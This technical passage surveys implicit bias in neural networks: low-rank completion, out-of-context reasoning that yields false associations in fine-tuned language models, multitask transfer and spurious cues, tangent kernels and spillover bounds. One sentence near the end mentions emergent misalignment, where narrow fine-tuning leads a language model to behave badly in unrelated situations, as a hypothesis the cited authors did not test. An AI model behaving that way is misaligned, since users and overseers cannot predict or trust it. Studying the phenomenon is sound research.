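With two or more hidden units, the network could fit the labels with any response z in the missing cell, so z depends on the implicit bias of training. Two measures of the size of the whole table are smallest at different values of z. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The *nuclear norm* is the sum of the singular values, and for z up to 1 it equals √(4 + (1 − z)²).

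| Response z in the missing cell | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The single-layer model arrives at z = 0, which gives the table its smallest Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm is smallest at z = 1, the only value that gives the table a *rank* of 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row.

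This is consistent with the bound for deep linear networks because e₂ is orthogonal to task B's inputs but not to task A's, which include e₂ itself. Training on task A changes the first layer's weights along e₂, and task B's output depends on the same layer. In the decomposition for deep linear networks, the overlap term for task B has a coefficient for every training input of every task. Training would still have little effect on the response to a third input orthogonal to both e₁ and e₂ if the first layer started near zero.

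### Why small initial weights favour low rank

When training starts from tiny weights, the residuals nearly equal the labels, with a zero in the missing cell. This table of residuals has singular values of 1.62 and 0.62, and each layer's weights grow exponentially along the matching directions at rates proportional to those values. If the weights along both directions start at 0.001, those along the weaker direction have reached only about 0.014 by the time those along the stronger one reach about 1. Responses depend on the product of the two layers' weights, so the weaker direction then contributes only about 0.0002.

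The stronger direction alone gives a nonzero response in the missing cell, about 0.38 times the task A response to e₁. Further training adjusts this direction until it fits all three labels, which leaves no residual for the weaker direction to fit. By then the response in the missing cell has reached 1.

In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) observed this sequence in larger tables. Starting from tiny weights, the network first approached the best rank-1 fit, then the best rank-2 fit, and so on until it fitted the data. With larger initial weights, the final table usually had a higher rank than fitting the data required.

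They also found that the low-rank result depends on whether the labelled cells form a connected set, in which one can get from any cell to any other by moving between labelled cells in the same row or column. The three cells in our example are connected through the duck, which has a label for both tasks. If we remove task A's label for the duck, each task has a different labelled input. The hidden-layer vectors for the two inputs then grow along unrelated random directions, and task B's response to e₂ ends near the cosine of the angle between those directions. With 10,000 hidden units, this cosine is typically about 0.01. Transfer in this example therefore requires both a shared layer and inputs that are common to the tasks, or at least overlap.

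### Limits of the nuclear-norm account

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) traces the nuclear-norm account to a conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues. The conjecture is that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, with small steps and initial weights near zero, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Our example can't test this conjecture because minimizing the nuclear norm and minimizing the rank both give z = 1.

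Minimizing the nuclear norm and minimizing the rank give different answers if we change task A's label for the duck from 1 to 0.1. The nuclear norm is then smallest at z = 0.1, but the table has rank 1 only at z = 1 × 1/0.1 = 10. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, networks with sufficiently small initial weights consistently found the lowest-rank table when the labelled cells were connected. Here, that would mean a response of 10.

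Razin and Cohen analysed the extreme case, with a label of 0. The nuclear norm is smallest at z = 0, but no table that fits these labels has rank 1. They proved that under gradient flow from a balanced random start, z grows without limit with probability at least one half as the training loss approaches zero, even though every label is 0 or 1. This happens because the table's determinant never changes sign during training. The determinant is z times task A's response to e₁, minus the product of the other two responses, so it equals −1 for an exact fit. If it starts positive, the network can approach a fit only if z grows while task A's response to e₁ shrinks towards zero.

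Other evidence favours rank over the nuclear norm. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), factored models recovered low-rank tables from few entries more accurately than nuclear-norm minimisation did. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also treats rank minimisation as the more useful description. These results concern squared loss, and the nuclear norm has firmer support for the cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

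### Out-of-context reasoning in language models

Suppose we fine-tune a language model on sentences saying that certain people live in Paris and that some of them speak French. The model may then answer "French" when asked about someone whose language the training data never mentioned. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that this ability, called *out-of-context reasoning*, produces both correct inferences and false associations.

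Their simplified problem is a larger version of the two-by-two table. Each name is a separate coordinate, so different names are exactly orthogonal. Task A is "lives in", which has a label for every name, and task B is "speaks", which has labels for only some names.

The model is a transformer whose only layer is an attention layer. Attention combines information from earlier words. A *value* matrix W_V extracts information from those words, and an *output* matrix W_O turns the result into a response for each possible answer. One version of the model trains the two matrices separately, while the other trains a single matrix in place of their product. With enough inner dimensions, both versions can represent the same functions.

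Huang and colleagues used 80 names and 20 pairs of fact and implication, with four names per pair. The training data included the fact for all four names but the implication for only one. The factored and combined versions both fitted the training data perfectly. The factored version also got the implications right for the other three names, while the combined version had learned nothing that would distinguish one implication from another for those names.

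A small calculation shows what the nuclear norm predicts here. Let k names have labels for both tasks and m names for task A only, with all the labels equal to 1. If the missing responses all equal z ≤ 1, the squared nuclear norm of the table is

2k + m(1 + z²) + 2√(km)(1 − z)

This is smallest at z = √(k/m), or at z = 1 if k is at least m. With k = m = 1, we get the original two-by-two answer. The experiment has k = 1 and m = 3, which gives z = 0.58.

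Huang and colleagues' theorem has the same form. It covers cross-entropy loss and concerns *margins*, or how far the response for the correct answer exceeds the response for any other. With the weights scaled so that every training margin is at least 1, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has a margin of at least √(k/m) or 1, whichever is smaller, on each missing implication. For the combined matrix, the solution has the smallest Frobenius norm, and its margin over the other implications is zero.

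The guaranteed margin depends on the ratio of k to m, not on the number of examples. If one name in a hundred has both labels, the guaranteed margin is still about 0.1, and any positive margin is enough to choose the right answer.

The proof for the factored model assumes that the attention paid to each word is fixed, and it shows only that training approaches a point satisfying the standard first-order conditions for the nuclear-norm problem. That point need not be the minimum, though Huang and colleagues conjecture that it is under mild assumptions. They prove a stronger result for the model with the combined matrix, which never does better than guessing uniformly among the implications when trained from a particular symmetric start, even if its attention is trainable.

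They then fine-tuned five language models on invented names. Each test used five facts paired with five implications, and a fifth of the names had both a fact and its implication. One test used true pairs of cities and languages, and the others used unrelated pairs, such as a country and a programming language. The table gives the average rank of the expected implication among all ten candidate answers, where 0 means the model put it first.

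| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

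Random guessing would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only which five answers were implications, and guessed among them, would average 2. Of the 20 results for the unconnected pairs, 17 are below 2, so most of the models had learned at least some of the false associations. The evidence is weak in some cases, such as OLMo's 1.84 for professions and colours.

The first column is less informative about the mechanism, because the models probably learned in pretraining that people in Paris speak French. The false pairs are a better test because pretraining gave no support for them. The nuclear-norm calculation doesn't depend on whether the association is true. If the training data link two properties for some people, the same bias extends the link to others, whether the second property is a language or a favourite colour.

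### Transfer between noisy tasks

Tasks can also affect each other when no labels are missing. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, studied deep linear networks on two tasks, where every training input had a noisy label for each task. For each task, they compared the error of a network trained on both tasks with that of a network trained on that task alone, stopping each network's training at the best time.

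In the simplest case, each task depends on one direction in the input. The benefit of joint training then depends on each task's signal-to-noise ratio and on the alignment q, the inner product of the two input directions. The output directions don't affect the benefit, and neither does the sign of q, because each task has its own output weights, which can reverse the sign.

With 100 inputs and 50 outputs per task, a signal weaker than about 0.84 can't be detected in the leading directions of the noisy data, and the network can't learn it from that task alone. But two such signals can reinforce each other in joint training. If both have strength s, the combined data has a shared direction of strength s√(1 + q) and a difference direction of strength s√(1 − q). For s = 0.8 and q = 0.8, these strengths are 1.07 and 0.36. The threshold for the 100 combined outputs is 1, so the network can learn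 the shared direction but not the difference.

The drawback of transfer is losing that difference. Lampinen and Ganguli found that a task of strength 3 benefited from a well-aligned partner but did worse with a poorly aligned one. A task of strength 100 was barely affected, and any effect was harmful unless the alignment was very close. Nonlinear networks showed similar patterns. *Generalization in multitask deep neural classifiers* (Lee and Ndirango, 2019) extended the theory to classification and similarly concluded that related tasks with little noise help each other and unrelated ones can do harm.

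The same arithmetic applies to spurious features. If T tasks share a weak cue of strength s, its combined strength is s√T, while the threshold for learning it rises only as the fourth root of T. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs per task, the cue becomes learnable once T exceeds 1/(2s⁴). A cue of strength 0.5, which is too weak to learn from any one task, becomes learnable with nine tasks.

### Many tasks with the same core features

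Training on more tasks can also help a network ignore irrelevant features. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs with d dimensions, only r of which matter for any label. All the tasks share the first layer, and each has its own head. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the heads, then one on the shared layer.

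After the first step, each head reflects the labels of its own task. The second step then pulls together the representations of inputs that tend to have the same label across tasks. Inputs with the same core features have the same label in every task. By assumption, two inputs with different core features have the same label in half the tasks, so over many tasks the effects of their matching and differing labels cancel. The update therefore does not consistently pull together two birds that share only a background.

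With finitely many tasks, the cancellation is imperfect, and the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Collins and colleagues prove that with suitable settings, the first layer keeps a scaled-down version of its initial weights on the core features and almost none on the rest. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to d and roughly as 4ʳ. In a simulation with d = 32 and r = 3, spreading the same total number of examples over more tasks brought the first layer closer to the correct three dimensions.

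A single task may not reveal all the core features, even with unlimited data. In one family of tasks, the label depends on whether the number of negative features in some subset of the r core features is even or odd. If the subset is random, the chance that it includes all r features is 1 in 2ʳ, or one in eight for r = 3. Any core feature left out looks as irrelevant to that task as the background.

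The theorem covers only features that are irrelevant in every task. If a background correlated with the label in every task, inputs that shared it would have the same label more often than not. The same update would then strengthen the background, and the method couldn't distinguish it from a core feature.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, ask how many tasks a model needs before its internal state represents each underlying factor separately. In each task, the model must judge which side of a boundary a point with D coordinates lies on, given only noisy, transformed measurements of that point. If the model gives the correct probability for a task, that probability reveals the point's distance from the task's boundary. Distances from D boundaries in independent directions determine the point, just as a point on a map can be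 located from its distances to two crossing lines if one knows which side of each line it is on.

With at least D such tasks, an optimal classifier's internal state must provably contain an estimate of the point. A linear readout can approximately recover this estimate if the outputs are sigmoid-like. With far more than D random tasks, the directions representing the different factors also become orthogonal. The proof requires noise, because without it every correct probability would be 0 or 1 and would reveal only which side of the boundary the point is on.

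In experiments with two factors, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear readout to a recurrent network's state using three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth. The readout explained 96% of the variance in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97% when they fitted it on all four. Recurrent networks needed many more tasks than factors for their representations to become orthogonal, while small GPT-2 transformers needed only about as many. Adding noise in training could partly replace extra tasks. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that training on several tasks with shared layers seemed to encourage separate representations.

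If the shared layers represent the background in a separate direction, a new head can more easily ignore the background, or use it if it predicts that head's labels.

### When more tasks weaken a spurious feature

These effects combine in a simple case where ten tasks share a linear hidden layer that starts from tiny weights. A core feature has the same correlation with the label in every task. A spurious feature of equal size has that correlation in k tasks and none in the others. The two features are uncorrelated. Training first learns the input direction that is strongest across all the tasks, which contains both features in the following proportions.

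| Tasks in which the cue predicts the label | Weight on the cue relative to the core feature |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.62 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 |

A network trained only on the affected task would give both features equal weight. Adding nine unaffected tasks reduces the relative weight on the cue from 1 to 0.11, but the network then also gives the cue a weight of 0.11 on those nine tasks, even though it predicts nothing in their data. If the cue predicts the label in all ten tasks, adding tasks gives no protection.

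Varying the sign of the cue across tasks doesn't help either. If the cue goes with a label of +1 in five tasks and −1 in the other five, the shared layer learns it as a separate direction, as strong as the core feature, and each head gives it the sign that fits its task.

These proportions describe the early part of training. With one affected task, the network takes a little over three times as long to learn the second direction as the first. If every task has plenty of labels, each head then ends with the weights it would have learned alone, so the affected task returns to using the cue and the other nine stop using it. The benefit lasts only if something prevents the network from learning the second direction, such as early stopping or a shared layer too small to represent it.

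### When more tasks spread it

A feature can be legitimate for one task and spurious for another. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network that learns to recognise both cows and scenes. The network has to represent pastures to recognise scenes, and if cows usually appear in pastures, the cow classifier can use that representation too.

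For a pair of two-class tasks, whenever the two labels are correlated, the best classifier for each task on the training distribution provably gives some weight to the other task's features. This incentive comes from the correlation in the data, not from sharing layers. But sharing layers makes the other task's features easier to use, because a shared layer has to represent them anyway.

To test this, Hu and colleagues built datasets in which the correlation between the tasks' labels changed after training. One dataset showed two handwritten digits side by side, with a separate task for each. They measured what share of a classifier's sensitivity to its input came from the other task's features. Joint training raised this share from 0.261 to 0.328 and lowered accuracy under the changed correlation from 87.4% to 84.6%. On a second, synthetic dataset, the share rose from 0.128 to 0.246 and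 accuracy fell from 90.6% to 88.2%. Joint training gave slightly higher training accuracy on both datasets, so a poor fit to the training data does not explain the drops.

Hu and colleagues argue that the risk could grow with the number of tasks, because the shared layer has to represent every task's features. If each task has the same number of features and no two tasks share any, then for any one task, half of all the features belong to other tasks when there are two tasks, and seven eighths do when there are eight.

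One remedy divides the shared layer into modules and learns which modules each task should use. It penalises connections whose usefulness varies between data distributions, so it needs training data from more than one distribution. It improved performance by an average of 5.5% across five benchmarks.

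## Nonlinear networks and overlap between gradients

Most of the calculations so far concern models whose response is linear in the input. In a nonlinear network, the responses to two orthogonal inputs can still depend on the same weights in similar ways, and training on one input then changes the response to the other. This change depends on the overlap between the gradients of the two responses with respect to the weights, which can be large even when the inputs are orthogonal.

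### The tangent kernel

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the response to x changes as each weight increases. For squared loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by η(r₁∇f(x₁) + … + rₙ∇f(xₙ)), where rᵢ is the current residual of training input i. To first order, the response to x therefore changes by

η(r₁k(x, x₁) + … + rₙk(x, xₙ)), where k(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x')

The function k is the *tangent kernel*. In a linear model, the gradient of w·x with respect to w is x, so k(x, x') = x·x'.

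If the weights move so little that the gradients stay nearly constant, the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the vectors ∇f(x). Training to zero error then gives

response shift at x = k(x, X) K⁻¹ r

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and K is now the n by n table of kernel values among the training inputs. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that sufficiently wide networks stay close to this linear model if the step size is below a threshold. Stopping at time t inserts the same factor as before, I − e^(−Kt), in front of r. The coefficient and Gram-matrix bounds also carry over, provided that ε limits the kernel values k(x, xᵢ) instead of the inner products x·xᵢ.

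For a wide linear network, this changes nothing. Take two layers with m hidden units, standard normal starting weights W and v, and response v·Wx/√m. The kernel is

k(x, x') = (‖v‖²/m) x·x' + (Wx)·(Wx')/m

Both terms approach x·x' as m grows, so the kernel approaches 2x·x', and the factor of 2 cancels in k(x, X)K⁻¹. At finite width, the second term is typically about 1/√m for orthogonal unit inputs, or 0.01 with 10,000 hidden units. This term comes from training the upper layer, so it corresponds to the inherited term in deep linear networks when the weights move little.

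### A ReLU network at orthogonal inputs

When each hidden unit outputs max(0, wⱼ·x), the response is √(2/m) times the sum of vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) gives the kernel of this network for large m and standard normal starting weights. The kernel has one term for each layer.

The gradient for wⱼ is √(2/m) vⱼx if unit j is active on x, and zero otherwise. The first layer therefore contributes 2x·x' times the fraction of units active on both inputs to the inner product of the gradients at x and x'. This contribution is zero when the inputs are orthogonal.

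The second layer contributes twice the average of max(0, w·x) max(0, w·x') over the random weights. If x and x' are orthogonal and have length one, w·x and w·x' are independent standard normal numbers. The average of max(0, g) for such a number g is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so

k(x, x') = 2 × (1/√(2π))² = 1/π ≈ 0.32

For an input paired with itself, half the units are active, so the first layer contributes 2 × ½ = 1. The second layer also contributes 1, which is twice the average of max(0, g)². The diagonal value is therefore 2, about six times the overlap between orthogonal inputs.

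The overlap arises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden layer maps every input to a vector with a positive mean. For a small inner product u between unit inputs, the kernel is approximately 1/π + u, which is the linear kernel plus a constant. As u decreases from zero, the kernel first reaches zero at about u = −0.39, where the inputs are 113 degrees apart.

Suppose a network of this kind starts with zero responses and trains on n orthonormal inputs, all labelled 1. Every diagonal entry of K is 2 and every other entry is 1/π. By symmetry the coefficients are equal, and each is 1/(2 + (n − 1)/π). At a new unit input orthogonal to all of them,

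response shift = (n/π) / (2 + (n − 1)/π) = n / (n + 2π − 1)

Bietti and Mairal also give a recursion for deeper networks, from which we can calculate the other rows of this table.

| Hidden ReLU layers | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear model) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

This expression has the same form as the response to a spurious cue that every training example shares, ns²/(1 + ns²). Here s² = 1/(2π − 1), or about 0.19, and the shared cue is the positive mean of the hidden layer, which every input has, including the new one.

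If half the labels are +1 and half are −1, their contributions cancel and the shift is zero. In general, the shift is the formula's value multiplied by the average label. In Waterbirds, about 77% of the training images show landbirds, so the average label is −0.54. A wide ReLU network trained on that many orthonormal inputs with the same label frequencies would move its response to an orthogonal input to about −0.54, which means "landbird". It would also classify the sheet music as a landbird if the sheet music were orthogonal to every training input.

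For nearly orthogonal inputs, the approximation 1/π + u turns the coefficient bound into

|response shift| ≲ |a₁ + … + aₙ|/π + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

where ε limits the inner products of the inputs, as it originally did. The second term is the linear bound. The first remains even when ε is zero, and it depends only on whether the coefficients cancel.

Not every nonlinearity has this effect. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) notes that the tanh kernel for random hidden features is zero at orthogonal inputs because tanh is an odd function. Training the first layer adds only a term proportional to x·x', so orthogonal inputs still don't interact. Adding a trainable constant to the output would make them interact, since it adds 1 to every kernel value.

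### Learning a constant answer

With squared loss, the best constant prediction is the average label. A ReLU network trained on enough orthonormal inputs outputs nearly this average at any unit-length input orthogonal to them. If the network has no bias terms, however, its output is proportional to the length of the input. Such a network with one hidden layer, trained on 100 positive examples, would output 9.5 at an orthogonal input of length ten.

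*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, by Katie Kang and colleagues, reports a similar tendency in ordinary trained networks, based on experiments with eight image and text datasets and three loss functions. The networks' predictions were generally closer to the best constant answer when a separate, simple classifier could more easily distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. Adversarial inputs were among the exceptions.

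Kang and colleagues found a mechanism different from the one in the kernel calculation. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the main directions of the later layers' weights, so their signals shrank as they passed through the network and the constant terms accounted for more of the output. When the researchers replaced the signal near the end of the network with zero, the output was close to the best constant answer.

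Their theory shows that, in deep ReLU networks with one constant term at the output, this constant is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If those examples have the same class frequencies as the whole dataset, the constant favours the more common class. If the two classes are equally common among those examples, the constant is zero, even when one class is more common overall.

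Whether reverting to a constant is safe depends on what the labels represent. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for choosing each of ten image classes and for abstaining, where a correct class earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as they added noise to the images. A standard classifier almost never abstained.

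A network also learns the constant early. In the example with 100 orthonormal inputs and one hidden layer, the eigenvalue of K for equal residuals on all inputs is 33.5, while every other eigenvalue is 1.7. Training therefore removes an error shared by all the labels 20 times as fast as errors that differ between them.

In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for linear networks with constant terms, assuming a symmetry in the data. In their experiments, convolutional networks approached the average label before they learned to distinguish the inputs. People learning the same kind of task over three days showed a similar early bias.

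Convolutional networks without constant terms also did this on ordinary MNIST digits, whose images share a large mean. When Rubruck and colleagues placed the digit classes in orthogonal subspaces of a larger image, the effect disappeared. The ReLU calculation predicts that the effect would weaken in that case, but not disappear. With eight mutually orthogonal classes and identical images within each class, a fully connected ReLU network would learn the constant about 2.5 times as fast as the differences between classes. A convolutional layer without constant terms outputs zero on blank patches, so digits in separate regions may not produce overlapping activations in that layer. This could explain why the effect disappeared, but the experiment did not test it.

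### A lower bound on spillover

The bounds so far limit how much training can change a response. Awasthi and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes responses to other inputs. They define this change, which they call *spillover*, as half the average squared response shift over an *evaluation distribution*, a set of inputs whose responses fine-tuning was not meant to change.

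Their measure of overlap, γ, depends on the directions in weight space that fine-tuning can use, which are the weighted sums of the gradients at the fine-tuning inputs. For each unit vector v in one of these directions, we average (∇f(x)·v)² over the evaluation inputs, and γ² is the smallest of these averages. If γ² is 0.01, moving the weights a small distance δ in any of these directions changes the evaluation responses by at least 0.1δ in root mean square, to first order.

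For a linear model, the proof takes two lines. The weight change Δw lies in the span of the fine-tuning inputs, so the average squared response shift is at least γ²‖Δw‖². The earlier lower limit on ‖Δw‖, which is ‖r‖/√λ_max(K), then gives

average squared response shift ≥ γ²‖r‖² / λ_max(K)

The theorem extends this result to nonlinear networks, with an unspecified constant factor on the right-hand side. It assumes squared loss and gradient descent that converges with small steps. It also assumes that the gradients at the fine-tuning inputs are linearly independent and change at a limited rate as the weights move. The gradients at the evaluation inputs must also change at a limited rate on average.

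The initial residual also has to be small. One condition bounds it by a multiple of γλ_min(K)² divided by terms that include how fast the gradients change. This bound is strict if two fine-tuning examples have nearly the same gradient, because λ_min(K) is then close to zero.

The proof shows that the residuals shrink geometrically, so the weights follow a short path, though they must still move at least ‖r‖/(2√λ_max(K)) to fit the labels. Because the gradients turn slightly as the weights move, Δw can have a component outside the span of the initial gradients, but its size is at most proportional to ‖r‖². Treating the network as linear introduces an error of the same order in the responses. Halving the residual therefore halves the main effect and quarters the bounds on these errors, so the main effect dominates when the residuals are small enough.

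For linear regression we can compute the bound from the data. If the fine-tuning inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ₁, and the evaluation inputs have covariance matrix Σ₂, the spillover is at least a constant times

‖r‖² Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / Tr(Σ₁)²

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of a fine-tuning input is Tr(Σ₁), so K is close to Tr(Σ₁) times the identity if there are few enough examples. Similarly, γ² is about Tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/Tr(Σ₁), and dividing by λ_max(K) gives the second factor of Tr(Σ₁).

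Suppose both kinds of input are random in 10,000 dimensions with typical length one, and we fine-tune on 100 examples with residuals of size 1. The trace ratio is 1/10,000 and ‖r‖² is 100, so the average squared shift is about 0.01 and the typical shift is about 0.1. This matches the earlier example of 100 small inner products with random signs.

### Experiments on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on inputs made of five vectors with 80 coordinates each. In the main test, vectors from population A lay near one six-dimensional subspace and those from population B near another, and the two subspaces shared up to six directions. The researchers first trained the models on both populations, then fine-tuned them on 32 examples from A with altered labels. They measured how much the models' responses on B shifted, averaging over 40 trials.

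| Model | Average squared shift on B, no shared directions | All six directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| One attention layer and a small network | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The increase was 60-fold for the linear model and 24-fold for the attention model. Two-layer ReLU networks showed a similar trend. The attention model could fit altered labels on both populations at once, so B was not simply hard to learn.

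The experiments support the claim that spillover depends on overlap better than they support the exact theorem. The theorem covers gradient descent, but all fine-tuning used 50 steps of Adam, which can leave the span of the gradients. The linear formula also requires far fewer examples than there are directions in which the fine-tuning inputs vary. The inputs from A vary mainly in 5 × 6 = 30 directions, so 32 examples are too many. Spillover also rose with overlap in runs with 8 and 16 examples, which come closer to meeting this requirement.

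A second experiment tested whether a model's responses change less on inputs further from the fine-tuning data. Both populations had mean zero and varied equally in all directions, but the variance of B was up to 80 times that of A (the appendix gives 64). Spillover on B increased with its variance, so greater distance from the fine-tuning data did not reduce the change.

But increasing the variance makes inputs longer, up to about nine times as long for B. Their directions don't change, so the cosine similarities between A and B stay the same. In a linear model, an input nine times as long has a response shift nine times as large, so spillover has to grow. An input can be far from the training data and almost parallel to it, or close by and orthogonal. This test rules out distance as a general explanation of spillover, but it doesn't show what happens as inputs become more orthogonal. The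 subspace test comes closer to showing that.

In a third test, penalizing distance from the pretrained weights substantially reduced how far the attention model's weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. In the earlier example with a hundred orthonormal inputs, a penalty of strength 1 halves both the intended and unintended changes. Preventing spillover without weakening the edit requires changing the directions in which the weights move.

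Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap between gradients could help explain *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They did not test this on a large language model.

### Between the lower and upper bounds

The Gram-matrix bound is an upper limit on the shift that any residual of a given length can cause at one input. The spillover bound is the smallest shift, averaged over many inputs, that a residual of that length can cause. Both bounds hold for a linear model or a fixed kernel, but they can be far apart.

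In the earlier example of 100 orthonormal inputs with residuals of size 1, suppose every kernel value between an evaluation input and a fine-tuning input is 0.01 or −0.01, with independent random signs. Then γ is 0.01, and the typical shift equals its lower bound of 0.1. The Gram-matrix bound allows a shift of 1, which an evaluation input reaches only if all its kernel values have the same signs as the corresponding residuals.

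For the ReLU network, the lower bound can be far below the actual change. Let the evaluation inputs be unit vectors orthogonal to all the fine-tuning inputs, so that every kernel value between the two sets is 1/π. With one fine-tuning example, the lower bound equals the actual shift of 0.16. With two or more, γ is zero, because raising the response on one fine-tuning input and lowering it on another by the same amount has no effect on the evaluation responses. The lower bound is then also zero, but with 100 examples, all labeled positive, the evaluation responses shift by 0.95.

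A small γ therefore means only that some edit to those examples would have had little effect elsewhere, which doesn't show that a particular edit is safe. Adding fine-tuning examples never raises γ and may lower it. To guarantee against spillover, one needs the upper bound or a direct calculation of k(x, X)K⁻¹r for the particular edit.

### When the kernel changes during training

All of these kernel formulas assume that the gradients hardly change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this *lazy training* and give a condition that guarantees it for squared loss:

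(length of the initial residual) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the gradients)² ≪ 1

where the derivatives are those of the training responses with respect to the weights. The condition depends on the scale of the model as well as its width. For a network whose initial responses are zero, multiplying the output by a large constant makes training lazy at any width.

The small two-layer linear network from earlier shows the effect of the residual. It starts with weights (0.6, 0.8) and 1 and trains on the single input (1, 0). Its kernel is 1.36 between the training input and itself, and 0.48 between the training input and the orthogonal input (0, 1).

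| Label for (1, 0) | Chizat and colleagues' ratio | Shift at (0, 1), fixed kernel | Actual shift at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The fixed kernel predicts the shift almost correctly for the smaller correction, even though the ratio is not very small. For the larger correction, it predicts twice the actual shift.

A fixed kernel can also fail to predict nearly all of a shift. In the table with two tasks and one missing label, suppose the shared layer has 10,000 hidden units and all weights start tiny and random. The gradient for the missing response has almost no overlap with the gradients for the three labelled ones, so a fixed kernel predicts a response of about 0.01 in the missing cell. The trained network gives 1, because training aligns the weights of the two tasks. By the end of training, the kernel between the missing response and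 each of two labelled ones has grown to half its diagonal value.

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images and found that the relative change in the kernel was nearly proportional to one over the width. But in experiments by Chizat and colleagues, practical convolutional networks performed worse when trained lazily, which suggests that much of their usual success depends on their gradients changing during training.

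Fine-tuning is a more favourable case because a pretrained model often needs only small changes. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that language models fine-tuned with prompts can behave like a fixed kernel under specific conditions. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. They measured the discrepancy between the result and a linearised model whose gradients stay fixed.

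They also penalised the distance from the pretrained weights. On a grammar task, their strongest penalty reduced the weight movement from 0.96 to 0.28, but the gap between the two models' responses fell only from 1.47 to 1.06. On a sentiment task, a weak penalty reduced the movement from 2.52 to 1.59, but the gap grew from 2.79 to 3.40. Small weight changes therefore don't ensure that a fixed kernel predicts the responses well. In theory, the penalty controls the error, but these measurements don't justify assuming that ordinary fine-tuning is linear.

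An exact formula exists even when the kernel changes. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, credit it to Pedro Domingos. Under gradient flow on squared loss, it adds up the effects of all the infinitesimal steps:

response shift at x = ∫ (r₁(t)kₜ(x, x₁) + … + rₙ(t)kₜ(x, xₙ)) dt

Here kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t and rᵢ(t) is the residual at that time. If every kₜ(x, xᵢ) stays below ε in absolute value throughout training, the shift is at most ε times the accumulated absolute residuals. This is the same as the coefficient bound, except that the gradients must remain nearly orthogonal for the whole run, which is much harder to check than orthogonality at the start.

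Real training takes finite steps and often uses other optimisers. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, derive a version of the formula for gradient descent whose error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes this error by following the test input's gradient along each step while holding the training gradients fixed. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Their version gives the expected response, with an error proportional to the step size, and their smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks. For Adam, the kernel gives different weights to different gradient coordinates.

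These formulas can explain a response shift only after training, because kₜ depends on the course of the training run. Before training, a linear analysis can reliably predict the first steps, and also the final responses if the gradients barely change. If they change more, the analysis still gives hypotheses to test about later training, such as that the effects of cues shared by many examples add up, and that changes spread between inputs with similar gradients.

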